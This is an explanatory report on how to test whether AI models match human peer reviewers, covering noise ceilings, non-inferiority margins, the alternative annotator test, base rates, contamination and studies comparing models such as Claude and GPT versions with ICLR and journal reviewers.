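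The calculation treats each rating as the sum of a consensus and an error. The consensus is the average rating the paper would get from infinitely many reviewers. If two reviewers' errors are unrelated, their ratings correlate only because of the consensus. Their correlation, *r*, then equals the share of the variance in one reviewer's ratings that comes from the consensus. This share is the rating's reliability.

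Averaging *k* reviewers leaves the consensus alone and divides the variance of the errors by *k*, so the Spearman–Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), gives the reliability of the average. Unreliable measurements also weaken any correlation between them, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

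A held-out reviewer and the other two reviewers all track the same consensus, so their underlying correlation is 1. For the ICLR data this gives

0.20 = √(*r* × 2*r* / (1 + *r*))

Solving for the expected correlation between two single reviewers gives *r* ≈ 0.15, so the mean of two reviewers has a reliability of about 0.26. A perfect evaluator reproduces the consensus without error, so its reliability is 1. Its correlation with the mean of two reviewers, √0.26 ≈ 0.51, is the noise ceiling.

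The same formulas give the expected result of other comparisons on these data.

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with another reviewer | 0.15 |
| One reviewer with the mean of two others | 0.20 |
| One reviewer with the mean of three others | 0.23 |
| Mean of three reviewers with the mean of two others | 0.30 |
| Perfect evaluator with one reviewer | 0.39 |
| Perfect evaluator with the mean of two reviewers | 0.51 |
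| Perfect evaluator with the mean of three reviewers | 0.59 |
| One reviewer with a mean of three that includes that reviewer | 0.66 |

The table shows how misleading the shortcut can be. If an AI were exactly as good as an average reviewer, it would correlate at 0.23 with the mean of three reviewers, while two humans would correlate at 0.15 with each other. A developer could report that the AI exceeds human agreement by about half, though it is no better than the reviewers. The last row shows the opposite mistake, where a single reviewer appears to beat a perfect evaluator because the average includes that reviewer's own rating.

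The threshold also depends heavily on the choice of standard. An AI compared against the mean of two reviewers needs 0.20 to match a single reviewer and 0.30 to match the average of a panel of three. Even a perfect evaluator would fail a threshold of 0.75.

A ceiling from one conference does not carry over to another. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before the authors replied. The correlation between two equivalent averages equals the reliability of each, so a perfect evaluator's scores could have had a correlation of √0.575 ≈ 0.76 with either committee's average. The ceiling was higher at NeurIPS partly because each average covered more reviewers and partly because individual reviewers agreed more with each other.

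The choice of measure matters as well as the choice of reference. Suppose the variance of a single reviewer's ratings is 1, with 0.15 from the consensus and 0.85 from error. The average squared gap between a held-out reviewer and the mean of two others is then 0.85 + 0.85/2 ≈ 1.27, because errors on both sides widen it. The gap is 0.15 + 0.85/2 ≈ 0.58 for a program that gives every paper the same average score, and about 0.42 for a perfect evaluator. By this measure, a program that cannot tell papers apart scores much better than a human reviewer and close to a perfect evaluator.

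Alignment as Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured it has the same weakness, because it also depends on the size of the gap. Sonnet's lead over the humans may partly reflect ratings that stay near the middle of the scale. The model did better than guessing, giving an accepted paper a higher score than a rejected one about 71% of the time. But when the researchers rewrote each paper in a confident and a cautious style, it tended to score the confident version higher, a bias that could not be detected from its high alignment.

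### What the ceiling assumes

The calculation assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If they share a prejudice, it counts as part of the consensus, and the formula's "perfect" evaluator shares it too. An evaluator without the prejudice would score below the ceiling. Guo reduces this problem by using first-round reviews, written before reviewers could influence one another in discussion, but two reviewers may still have consulted the same AI. In a survey Guo cites, 22.5% of reviewers under a no-AI policy at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, said they had used AI anyway. An AI evaluator that shares errors with AI-assisted reviewers can exceed the ceiling.

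The calculation also assumes that all reviewers are equally good. If the correlation between reviewers is 0.15, each one correlates with the consensus at √0.15 ≈ 0.39. But the correlation between reviewers would look the same if half of them correlated with the consensus at 0.60 and the other half at 0.18. Using the average reviewer as the standard would then mean asking the AI to match someone halfway between a careful reader and a careless one. The careful half would correlate with the mean of two colleagues at about 0.31, which would be a higher standard.

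The formulas are for ordinary correlations, while Guo used Spearman correlations, which compare ranks. The difference is probably not large, but the ICLR scale produces many ties, since 57.5% of first ratings were a 2. The safest reading of the ceiling is "about one half".

A tester should calculate the ceiling from as many papers as possible. In two overlapping samples of 99 and 119 ICLR papers, the held-out reviewers had correlations of 0.23 and 0.14 with the other reviewers, which would imply ceilings of 0.55 and 0.43. The figure of 0.51 comes from more than 36,000 papers and is much more stable, though it may not fit a small sample exactly.

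### How well three models rank papers

Guo used those two samples to compare AI models with human reviewers. The models read the submissions in November 2026, before ICLR decided on them, so they could not have learned the decisions in training. Each model received the main text without the authors' names, wrote a review with a rating, and then estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions. Guo used the percentiles for the comparison because the models rated almost every paper 2 or 3.

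For each paper, Guo drew one of the three human reviewers at random and used the mean of the other two as the reference, repeating this 2,000 times. The sample contained a larger share of highly rated papers than the conference as a whole, so Guo weighted the papers to correct for this.

| Model | Papers | Model's correlation | Held-out reviewer's correlation | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
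| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 | +0.21 | −0.01 to +0.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 | +0.17 | −0.04 to +0.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 | +0.17 | −0.04 to +0.36 |

The differences are medians over the random draws, so they need not equal one column minus the other.

All three models' rankings of the papers agreed more closely with the two remaining reviewers than the held-out reviewer's ranking did. Opus's 0.44 is also close to the estimated ceiling of 0.51. If both figures were exact, Opus would have a correlation of about 0.86 with the consensus, compared with 0.39 for a single reviewer. They are far from exact, but a large advantage is plausible because a single reviewer's rating is so noisy that a model that predicts reviewers' preferences consistently and with moderate accuracy could easily track their consensus better.

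The AI and the humans must judge the same papers. The two human figures differ because Opus returned percentiles for only 99 of the 119 papers, and the held-out humans happened to do better on those 99 than on the full sample. Comparing Opus's 0.44 with the humans' 0.14 on the full sample would have exaggerated its lead by almost half.

The models might have an advantage because a percentile has 101 values and a human rating has only four. Guo checked this by reducing the percentiles to four levels in the same proportions as the human ratings. The models' leads hardly changed, at +0.22 for Opus, +0.18 for Sol and +0.20 for Astra. A separate sample of 24 papers gives weaker support. In that sample, 16 of 20 models did better than the held-out human, but the differences ranged from −0.11 to +0.28, and all the models were compared on the same few papers and reviewers.

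The sample leaves out papers without a public preprint, and those tend to have lower ratings. The result also concerns only ranking and does not show that a model would accept the right number of papers. Versions of the same model can differ greatly in how many they accept.

### Showing that an AI is no worse

The interval for Opus runs from −0.01 to +0.42. It includes zero, so the data do not quite show that Opus ranks papers better than a single reviewer. It also includes an advantage of 0.4, so the data do not show that the two are equally good either. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality, because in a test as small as ten papers, almost any evaluator would be "not significantly different" from a human.

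A claim that an AI is "as reliable as humans" therefore needs a non-inferiority test, in which the tester has to show that the AI is not much worse. The tester first sets a margin, the largest acceptable shortfall from human reliability. The AI passes if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies below that margin.

Guo set no margin for this correlation, but suppose a tester had fixed one of 0.05 in advance. Opus would pass because the lower end of its interval, −0.01, is above −0.05. The two GPT models would barely pass, at −0.04. None of the three shows superiority, which would require a lower end above zero. None shows equivalence with a human either, because the whole interval would have to lie between −0.05 and +0.05, and these intervals are several times too wide.

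The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results. With a margin of 0.03, Opus would still pass but both GPT models would fail, so anyone who already knew the intervals could choose which models to approve by choosing the margin. They could also choose the analysis that gave the result they wanted. Opus's interval runs from +0.02 to +0.42 with the percentiles reduced to four levels, and from +0.01 to +0.44 without the weighting. A developer could have used either result to claim that Opus is better than a human reviewer, but the main analysis does not support that claim and should take precedence.

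Guo did set the rules in advance for a further test, which will use the actual ICLR decisions due on 16 December 2026. It will measure how often an accepted paper ranks above a rejected one. A model will count as comparable to a single reviewer if their scores on this measure are within 0.05 of each other, and as better or worse if they differ by at least 0.10.

A margin of 0.05 is less strict than it sounds, because it is more than a fifth of the held-out reviewer's 0.23. With a margin of 0.23, even an evaluator that scored papers at random would be acceptable. One way to avoid too loose a margin is to set it as a share of the human's advantage over chance, such as a tenth.

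A strict margin requires many papers. Judging by the width of Opus's interval, an AI exactly as good as a single reviewer would need roughly 3,700 papers to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05. Opus could pass with 99 only because its estimated lead was so large. An AI that only equals a human reviewer would probably fail if tested on 100 papers.

### The alternative annotator test

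Calderon and colleagues turn the held-out comparison into a procedure with a yes-or-no result, which they call the alternative annotator test:

1. At least three people independently judge the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The tester leaves one person out and, for each item, works out how closely that person and the model each match the others. With categories such as accept and reject, this is the share of the others who gave the same answer.
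3. The tester counts the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test shows whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. If so, the model "wins" against that person.
5. The tester repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The share of people the model wins against is its winning rate, and it passes if this is at least one half.

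The allowance makes this a form of non-inferiority test, so a model can win without outperforming any of the humans it is compared with. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) gives an example from a study of AI question answering, which compared an AI judge with three graduate students on 74 questions, with an allowance of 0.15. The AI judge and one student tied on 58 questions and each did better on eight, so both shares were 0.892 (66 of 74). The test counted this draw as a win for the AI.

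The other two students had slightly lower shares than the AI, so it won against all three. Recalculating from the published figures shows that with an allowance of ε = 0.10, the draw would no longer have counted as a win, but the AI would still have passed by winning against the other two. With no allowance, it would not have won against any of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.1 when the model would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They argue that experts are expensive and hard to find, so replacing them saves more and justifies accepting a somewhat worse model. They also advise a smaller allowance when the humans disagree a lot. The test's results are sensitive to the allowance chosen. Across ten datasets, nearly every model they examined failed with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly every one passed with an allowance above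 0.3.

For peer review, the argument about cost seems to lead to the wrong conclusion. With an allowance of 0.2, a reviewer could do better than the AI on 30% of papers and worse on only 12%, and the AI could still win if the sample were large enough. That may be acceptable if it saves reviewers' time, but it doesn't show that the AI is as reliable as an expert. A tester should also report the result without an allowance, and let whoever decides whether to use the AI weigh the savings.

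The test also works poorly when one answer is much more common than the other. In one dataset, people rated the factual consistency of AI-written summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. A small model, Mistral, passed on this criterion mainly because it also gave mostly top scores. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores.

A program that rejects every paper could pass for the same reason. At ICLR 2027, about 24% of first ratings were on the accepting side of the scale. Suppose that reviewers' accept-or-reject verdicts have a correlation of 0.15, like their ratings. When a reviewer favours a paper, two colleagues will then both reject it more often than they both accept it, by a margin of about 7% of all papers. On the papers this reviewer favours, the program does better than the reviewer if both colleagues reject and worse if both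 accept. It ties with the reviewer on all other papers. With enough papers, it would win even without an allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with the rarer answer, and anyone using the test on accept-or-reject decisions needs such a correction.

The test is also hard to apply to conferences, because its usual statistics need at least 30 items per person and few reviewers read that many papers for one conference. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had the same problem with 288 annotators who judged only ten pairs of texts each. The tests for individual annotators had so little statistical power that the winning rate was uninformative. The researchers instead pooled all the annotators and reported how often the model matched the rest of the group at least as well as the person left out. Calderon and colleagues propose almost the same figure, the average advantage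 probability, for comparing models with one another. Because ties count in the model's favour, this figure can be well above 50% for a model that is no better than the humans, so a tester should report the humans' figure beside it.

Like the noise ceiling, the test treats the group's opinion as the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible result by always giving the majority's answer, or the mean when the answers are numbers. Such a model would copy every error that most of the group shares.

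### When several ratings are defensible

These methods assume that each reviewer has one opinion of a paper. But a reviewer may think a weak accept and a weak reject are both reasonable, and choose one only because the form requires a single rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Unlike disagreement between reviewers, it can occur within a single reviewer.

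Forcing people to choose one answer can make the wrong AI look best. Suppose all the reviewers of 100 papers agree that only acceptance is defensible for 30, only rejection for 40, and either for the other 30. When they have to choose, they reject the 30 borderline papers, perhaps because the conference rejects most papers anyway.

Suppose the first AI recognises all three groups correctly but accepts the borderline papers when it has to choose. The second AI classifies the borderline papers as clear rejections and also rejects 10 of the papers that clearly deserve acceptance.

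| | Agreement when each must give one answer | Agreement on which answers are defensible |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 70% | 100% |
| Second AI | 90% | 60% |

A tester who collected only single answers would choose the second AI over the first, even though the second makes real mistakes and the first differs from the reviewers only in how it breaks ties. A conference could easily correct for that difference by telling the first AI what to do with borderline papers or by sending those papers to a human.

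Guerdan and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a text is toxic, relevant or factually accurate. The usual method, which allows one answer per person, sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by comparing all the answers that people and models considered reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge on the toxicity task but ranked second to last by the usual method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by that method, although its judgments were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's.

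If half of the reviewers vote to accept a paper, they may be divided into two firm camps, or they may all consider both answers reasonable and choose at random. The votes look the same in both cases, so adding reviewers would not show which is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, collecting one answer from each person reveals the underlying opinions only if the form has an option for every combination of answers that a person might consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell people to use it whenever they consider both answers reasonable.

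One recommendation is to ask people for every answer they find reasonable, then let whoever uses the AI decide how to handle the unclear cases. A moderator might remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while a conference might reject a paper only if accepting it would be indefensible.

In 2021, NeurIPS area chairs marked which of their decisions were changeable, which served a similar purpose. These marks covered about 30% of the cases where the committees disagreed, so indeterminacy may account for a good part of the disagreement. Reviewers could mark their scores in the same way with little extra effort. The tester would have to ask the AI the same question and use a measure that penalises listing too many answers, because otherwise an evaluator could do well by calling every score defensible.

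## Comparing AI evaluators with human reviewers

Whether an AI evaluator matches human reviewers depends on what a study compares. The best models' scores agree with human scores about as well as another reviewer's do, and in several blind comparisons judges preferred the models' written reviews. The evidence on accept-or-reject decisions is weaker, partly because the largest test used an old and inexpensive model. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others. A model can rank papers sensibly and still accept nearly all of them, and a reviewer whose advice helps authors may be poor at choosing what to publish.

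### Scores

Hatzel and colleagues compared six models with human reviewers on their 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.246 on average over five prompts and 0.381 with the best prompt. The correlation between human reviewers was 0.264, so with the best prompt the model seems to agree with a human reviewer more than another human does.

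This comparison favours the model, because the researchers matched its score for each paper with the closest human score. If two reviewers gave a paper 2 and 4, the model would get full credit for either score, and so would picking one of the two at random. Accepted papers in the sample had 2.0 reviews on average, but rejected papers had only about 1.1, so the researchers rarely had more than one human score to choose from for rejected papers. On those papers, the model's best correlation was 0.274, below the humans' 0.408. The human figure is also uncertain, because only 26 rejected papers had more than one review.

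Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested three commercial models on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 aligned with human scores better than held-out humans did (0.882 against 0.835). Because that measure favours scores near the middle of the scale, predicting acceptance is a useful second test. ICLR had accepted half of these papers, so giving every paper a 50% chance would have produced a mean squared error of 0.250. When the researchers converted Sonnet's scores into probabilities of acceptance, the error was 0.215, only about a seventh lower.

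Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three models' ratings with ICLR's decisions on 300 papers from the same year. They chose 100 oral presentations, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers on similar topics, and removed the decisions from the files. All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher ratings than rejected ones.

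The published test statistics fit a sample of 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers better than the full 200 and 100. Assuming the smaller sample, they imply that an accepted paper outscored a rejected one 79% of the time with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting ties as half. With the average human rating, the figure was 92%. This is too high a standard for a model, because the rating combines several reviewers' scores and the area chairs used those same ratings when making their decisions.

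None of the models rated oral papers significantly higher than posters. Human reviewers did, with median ratings of 6.5 for orals and 5.33 for posters. But their ratings helped determine which papers became orals, so the comparison may make the models look worse than they are. A second group of human reviewers might also have failed to identify ICLR's orals, given how little the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on theirs.

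The weakest result for AI comes from the largest sample. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025 from their titles and abstracts. Its ratings correlated at 0.204 with the average human score, while a single reviewer's score correlated at 0.445 with the other reviewers' average.

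| Papers | Model | Compared with | Model's result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 984, ACL Rolling Review | GPT-5.4, best prompt | Closest human score | Correlation 0.381 | 0.264 |
| 504, ICLR 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Human scores | Alignment 0.882 | 0.835 |
| 300, ICLR 2026 | GPT-5.4 | ICLR's decision | Accepted paper scores higher 79% of the time | 92% |
| 11,513, ICLR 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, abstracts only | Average human score | Correlation 0.204 | 0.445 |

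The rows use different measures, so a reader can compare a model with the humans in its own row but not with a model in another row. Some comparisons within a row are also unfair, because the first row favours the model and the third favours the humans. In Guo's ranking test, three newer models agreed with reviewers better than a held-out reviewer did. That test had a fairer design but used only about 100 papers.

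### Why 75% accuracy can be worthless

Developers often report how frequently an evaluator's decisions match a conference's. This figure means little without the base rate, the share of papers that the conference accepts. If a conference accepts 25 of 100 papers, a program that rejects every paper without reading it is 75% accurate.

An evaluator that accepts 25 papers at random does worse. It correctly accepts about 6 papers (25% of 25) and correctly rejects about 56 (75% of 75), for an accuracy of 62.5%. This is the chance level for kappa when an evaluator accepts 25 papers.

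| Evaluator | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 75 | 75% | 0 |
| Accepts 25 at random | 6.25 | 56.25 | 62.5% | 0 |
| Accepts 25, of which 10 are right | 10 | 60 | 70% | 0.20 |
| Accepts 25, of which 13 are right | 13 | 63 | 76% | 0.36 |

The first and last evaluators have almost the same accuracy, even though the first is useless and the last is about as good as a NeurIPS committee. The third is less accurate than the program that rejects everything, but 40% of its acceptances are correct, compared with 25% for a random choice.

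An evaluator that accepts the right number of papers needs a kappa above one third to beat "reject everything" at this acceptance rate. The NeurIPS committees, at about 0.35, were barely above that, so failing to beat this baseline is weaker evidence against an evaluator than it sounds.

Test results can also mislead when the share of accepted papers in the test set differs from that in the real submission pool. Suppose an AI accepts 70% of the papers that deserve it and rejects 70% of those that don't. If half the papers deserve acceptance, 70% of the AI's acceptances are correct. At a conference where only a quarter do, the AI would accept 17.5 good papers and 22.5 bad ones out of every 100 submissions, so only 44% of its acceptances would be correct. Accepted papers made up half of Macharla Vasu and colleagues' sample and two thirds of Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's, so neither sample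 shows directly how a model would perform on a real pool of submissions.

### From scores to decisions

Huang and Zhou tested decisions at a realistic base rate. They counted a paper as acceptable if its average human score was at least 6 out of 10, so rejecting every paper was right 59.5% of the time. They got decisions from GPT-4o-mini in three ways. In direct rating, the model scored each paper separately. In the other two, it compared papers in pairs, and the researchers turned its choices into scores using either the Elo system used for chess players or a Swiss tournament, where each round pairs papers with similar records.

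None of the three methods did better than rejecting every paper. Direct rating did worst at first, with a kappa of 0.004, because the model gave almost every paper a passing score. It gave a failing score to only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had placed below the threshold.

The model could still tell papers apart to some extent, but its scores were too high. When Huang and Zhou moved its threshold so that it rejected 59.5% of papers, as the humans did, kappa rose to 0.112, although the order of the papers had not changed. Direct rating now did better than Elo (0.079) and the Swiss tournament (0.078), and it needed far fewer model calls than Elo. A single human reviewer compared with the average of the others had a kappa of 0.341. At this base rate, a kappa of 0.112 corresponds to about 57% accuracy, and 0.341 to about 68% if the reviewer accepts the same share of papers as the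 group.

The results changed little when ICLR's actual decisions replaced the scores, though direct rating then beat rejecting every paper by 0.3 percentage points. Huang and Zhou conclude that none of these methods should be used on its own to accept or reject papers.

That conclusion is sound for GPT-4o-mini reading abstracts, but it provides little evidence about how the best models of late 2026 would perform reading whole papers. The researchers tested two other models on a smaller sample, and both did worse than GPT-4o-mini, but neither was a leading model. No test of this size has used a current leading model.

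Misplaced scores remain a problem in newer models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set their acceptance threshold at 4.5 out of 10. The open model Qwen3 VL gave rewritten versions of the papers they tested an average score of 8.0, while GPT-5.5 gave them 3.6. At that threshold, Qwen would accept nearly everything and GPT-5.5 would reject most papers, however well each model ranks them. Testers should therefore set each model's threshold on one group of papers and measure its decisions on another. Huang and Zhou used the true rejection rate of the papers they were testing. That was fine for finding the cause of the problem, but a conference with a score-based standard wouldn't know that rate in advance.

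A sample can give a misleading kappa even when its base rate is right. Elo had a kappa of 0.267 on 232 papers that Huang and Zhou selected so that the scores were spread evenly over most of the scale, but only 0.076 on all submissions. The share of acceptable papers was nearly the same in both sets, but most real submissions have scores close to the acceptance threshold, where a small error in judgment changes the decision.

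### The quality of the written review

A reviewer also has to explain what is wrong with a paper, and the most striking result on this task favours AI. King and Worthington used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to advise authors before they submit to a journal. The experts had to read the whole manuscript and write at least one and a half pages. Ten manuscripts had two reviews each, making 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

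Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two sets of conditions, one with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and the other with web search and a prompt written for the model. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then judged the human and AI reviews without knowing which was which. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). This keeps a judge's bias towards the text it reads first from deciding the result.

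*人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), on the Chinese news site 新浪网, reports that GPT-5.5 never preferred a human review overall. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gave the AI reviews an average of 8.7 and the human ones 6.0. The gap was widest on missing sources (9.55 against 4.73), but it depended on web search, without which Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. The gap was almost as wide on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), partly because many human reviewers did not mention the figures.

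*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors each judged ten pairs of reviews, not knowing that AI had written one in each pair, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

Two earlier comparisons on journal manuscripts contradict each other. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok found that human reviewers of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment. King and Worthington report that two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review. The editors gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher marks than the human reviewers on five of seven criteria.

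The *BMJ Open* result concerns the range and detail of the reviewers' points, while the cardiology result concerns editors' impressions of quality. A fluent, well-organised review with few original points could therefore do worse in the first comparison but better in the second.

### Objections to King and Worthington

Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, makes two objections to King and Worthington's study. First, an AI judged the AI's reviews, which is a problem if models make similar judgments. Second, the human editors did not read the papers as closely as an author or dedicated reviewer would, so they could not assess the scientific depth of the reviews.

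King and Worthington tried to answer the first objection with several checks. 新浪网 reports that they had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI's style without changing their arguments. GPT-5.5 still preferred none of them, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. When Claude and GPT took turns as reviewer and judge in a further 416 comparisons, AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model was judging.

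These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was simply rewarding a familiar style or a longer text. But two models may also share criteria for a good review. If both rate a complete list of missing tests above one deep criticism of the theory, changing a review's style won't correct for that. The editors' verdict is better evidence on this point because it doesn't depend on an AI judge.

The 87% agreement between GPT-5.5 and the editors adds nothing to this evidence, because GPT-5.5 never chose a human review. Any judge that always picks the AI review will agree with the editors whenever they pick it too, which they did in 26 of 30 cases, or 87%. The editors agreed with one another only 80% of the time, and 新浪网 concludes that editors see reviews more as the AI judge does than as their colleagues do. The same base-rate problem means that the comparison doesn't support this conclusion.

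To address the second objection, King and Worthington repeated the comparison after giving GPT-5.5 the full manuscript. According to Dolan, the AI review won at least 132 of 134 pairs. King and Worthington also had a model check individual statements in the reviews against the manuscript, counting a statement as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. For instance, one reviewer had complained that a paper had no robustness checks when they were in section 5. Of 956 checks on the human reviews, 152 (15.9%) found an error, compared with 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) for Claude without web search.

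The fact-checking seems reliable. People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude down. The model also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had inserted into reviews, without flagging any of an equal number of true ones.

Li's objection still stands in part. The human editors saw only the reviews, and the judge that saw the manuscripts was an AI. Nobody with expert knowledge of a manuscript compared its two reviews as a whole. The fact-check doesn't fill this gap, because a request for a pointless experiment contradicts nothing in the paper and so counts as correct.

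*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) also collects other critics' objections that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that an AI drew up the areas on which the reviews were compared, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still credits King and Worthington with thorough checks and agrees that AI models are excellent at reviewing papers.

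### Experts who read the papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* comes closer to what Li asks for. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, each in their own specialty. For each criticism, they judged first whether it was correct, then whether it mattered, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a composite of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from that human reviewer.

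The human standard here is unusually strict because it uses the best reviewer of each paper rather than an average one. But the instructions favoured the AI by limiting it to five criticisms per paper, so it had to pick its best, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, including remarks about typos. GPT-5.2's review as a whole matched or beat the top human's on only 48.6% of papers, according to CMU, which led the project.

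The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top human did, whereas King and Worthington found about a third as many errors in the AI reviews as in the human ones. Part of the difference may come from model progress, since Claude Opus 4.8 is newer, and part comes from how an error is defined. A specialist can reject a criticism because it ignores how people in the field work, even if nothing in the manuscript contradicts it.

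Which reviewer looks best can also depend on how many comments each one makes. *On the limits* compares its own reviewing tool with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service, on an automated version of its test. It reports that 95.5% of its tool's comments were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 59.8% of Stanford's. But its tool made 4.7 comments per paper, and Stanford's made 11.1. By these figures, an author would get about 4.5 good comments from the paper's tool and 6.6 from Stanford's, but Stanford's would also give them four or five bad ones.

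The value of the longer list depends on how the author has to use it. Someone improving a draft can skip the bad comments, but an author answering a journal must usually reply to each one. Li describes the dread of having to rebut an AI's list of more than 30 points, and notes that no study has tested how AI reviews affect the normal cycle of criticism and reply.

Authors know their own papers best, but they also disagree about whether human or AI reviews are better. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The participants overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check a manuscript before submission to using it to replace human reviewers. In the much larger AAAI-26 survey, however, participants preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. Li's conclusion that authors generally prefer human reviews is therefore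 too strong. Li also concedes that authors may be biased towards whichever review requires less work from them.

### Why the results conflict

Some of these conflicts come from differences in the human baseline. A single reviewer's ranking had a correlation of 0.445 with the other reviewers' average at ICLR 2025 but only 0.20 at ICLR 2027. An AI with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore fall below the human baseline in 2025 but above it in 2027. The drop could have happened without reviewers getting worse, because the 2027 scores date from before any discussion, while public scores from earlier years usually date from after it, and the rating scale also changed.

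Other conflicts disappear once the tasks are distinguished. King and Worthington's reviewers were there to help authors and were instructed not to focus on whether a paper met any particular journal's standard. As Turner points out, the study doesn't address the choice of what to publish. Claude Opus 4.8 could therefore give better advice than paid experts even if it were no better than GPT-4o-mini at predicting ICLR's decisions. The study provides evidence about advising authors, so it doesn't prove that AI can replace a programme committee.

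Models may also do well on old papers because their training data included the outcomes. Conferences publish accepted papers and sometimes reviews, and both can end up in that data. A model that has memorised a paper from the proceedings can label it as accepted without judging it. It may also identify the authors from the title even when their names are missing.

To prevent models from having already seen the reviews or decisions, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez chose models whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission period and turned off web search. Macharla Vasu and colleagues required only that training had ended before 2026. Their models could not have learned the decisions in training, but the reviews were already public in 2025, so a model trained late that year could have seen some of the scores it was supposed to predict. The risk is greater for the accepted papers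 in Hatzel and colleagues' sample, which all came from ACL's 2025 conference.

King and Worthington checked for the same problem by comparing old and new manuscripts. Without web search, Claude's reviews scored 8.2 on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier, many of which could have been published before it was trained, and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026. Memory therefore seems to have helped it very little. The check doesn't cover the version of Claude with web search, which might have found the published paper, with the corrections other reviewers had asked for.

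The safest test uses papers still awaiting decisions, as Guo's did. The tester has to wait for the decisions, but no model can have memorised them.

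## Testing whether an AI evaluator agrees with itself

Most comparisons of AI with human reviewers use a single run of one version of each model. A second run, a later version or another model might have given different scores. A tester should measure each of these effects separately by changing one thing at a time.

| Test | What changes | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Nothing but the run | Papers, prompt, model version, software and settings |
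| Different models | The model | Papers, prompt, rating scale and, when comparing decisions, the share of papers accepted |
| Successive versions | The version | Papers, prompt, software and settings |

Each run needs a fresh session, because a model that can see its earlier review may copy the score. The software used to run the model can also affect its scores, because developers' tools add standing instructions to the user's prompt. When Guo ran Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's coding tool, the model rated 82% of papers on the accepting side of the scale. Replacing the tool's instructions with a single line lowered this accept share to 57%.

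### The same model run again

Published figures for repeat runs seem to contradict each other. Researchers at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same score all ten times, so the figure in the title is actually the share that did not drift. Yet *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two steadiest AI reviewers it tested changed a paper's rating between two runs only 5% and 6% of the time.

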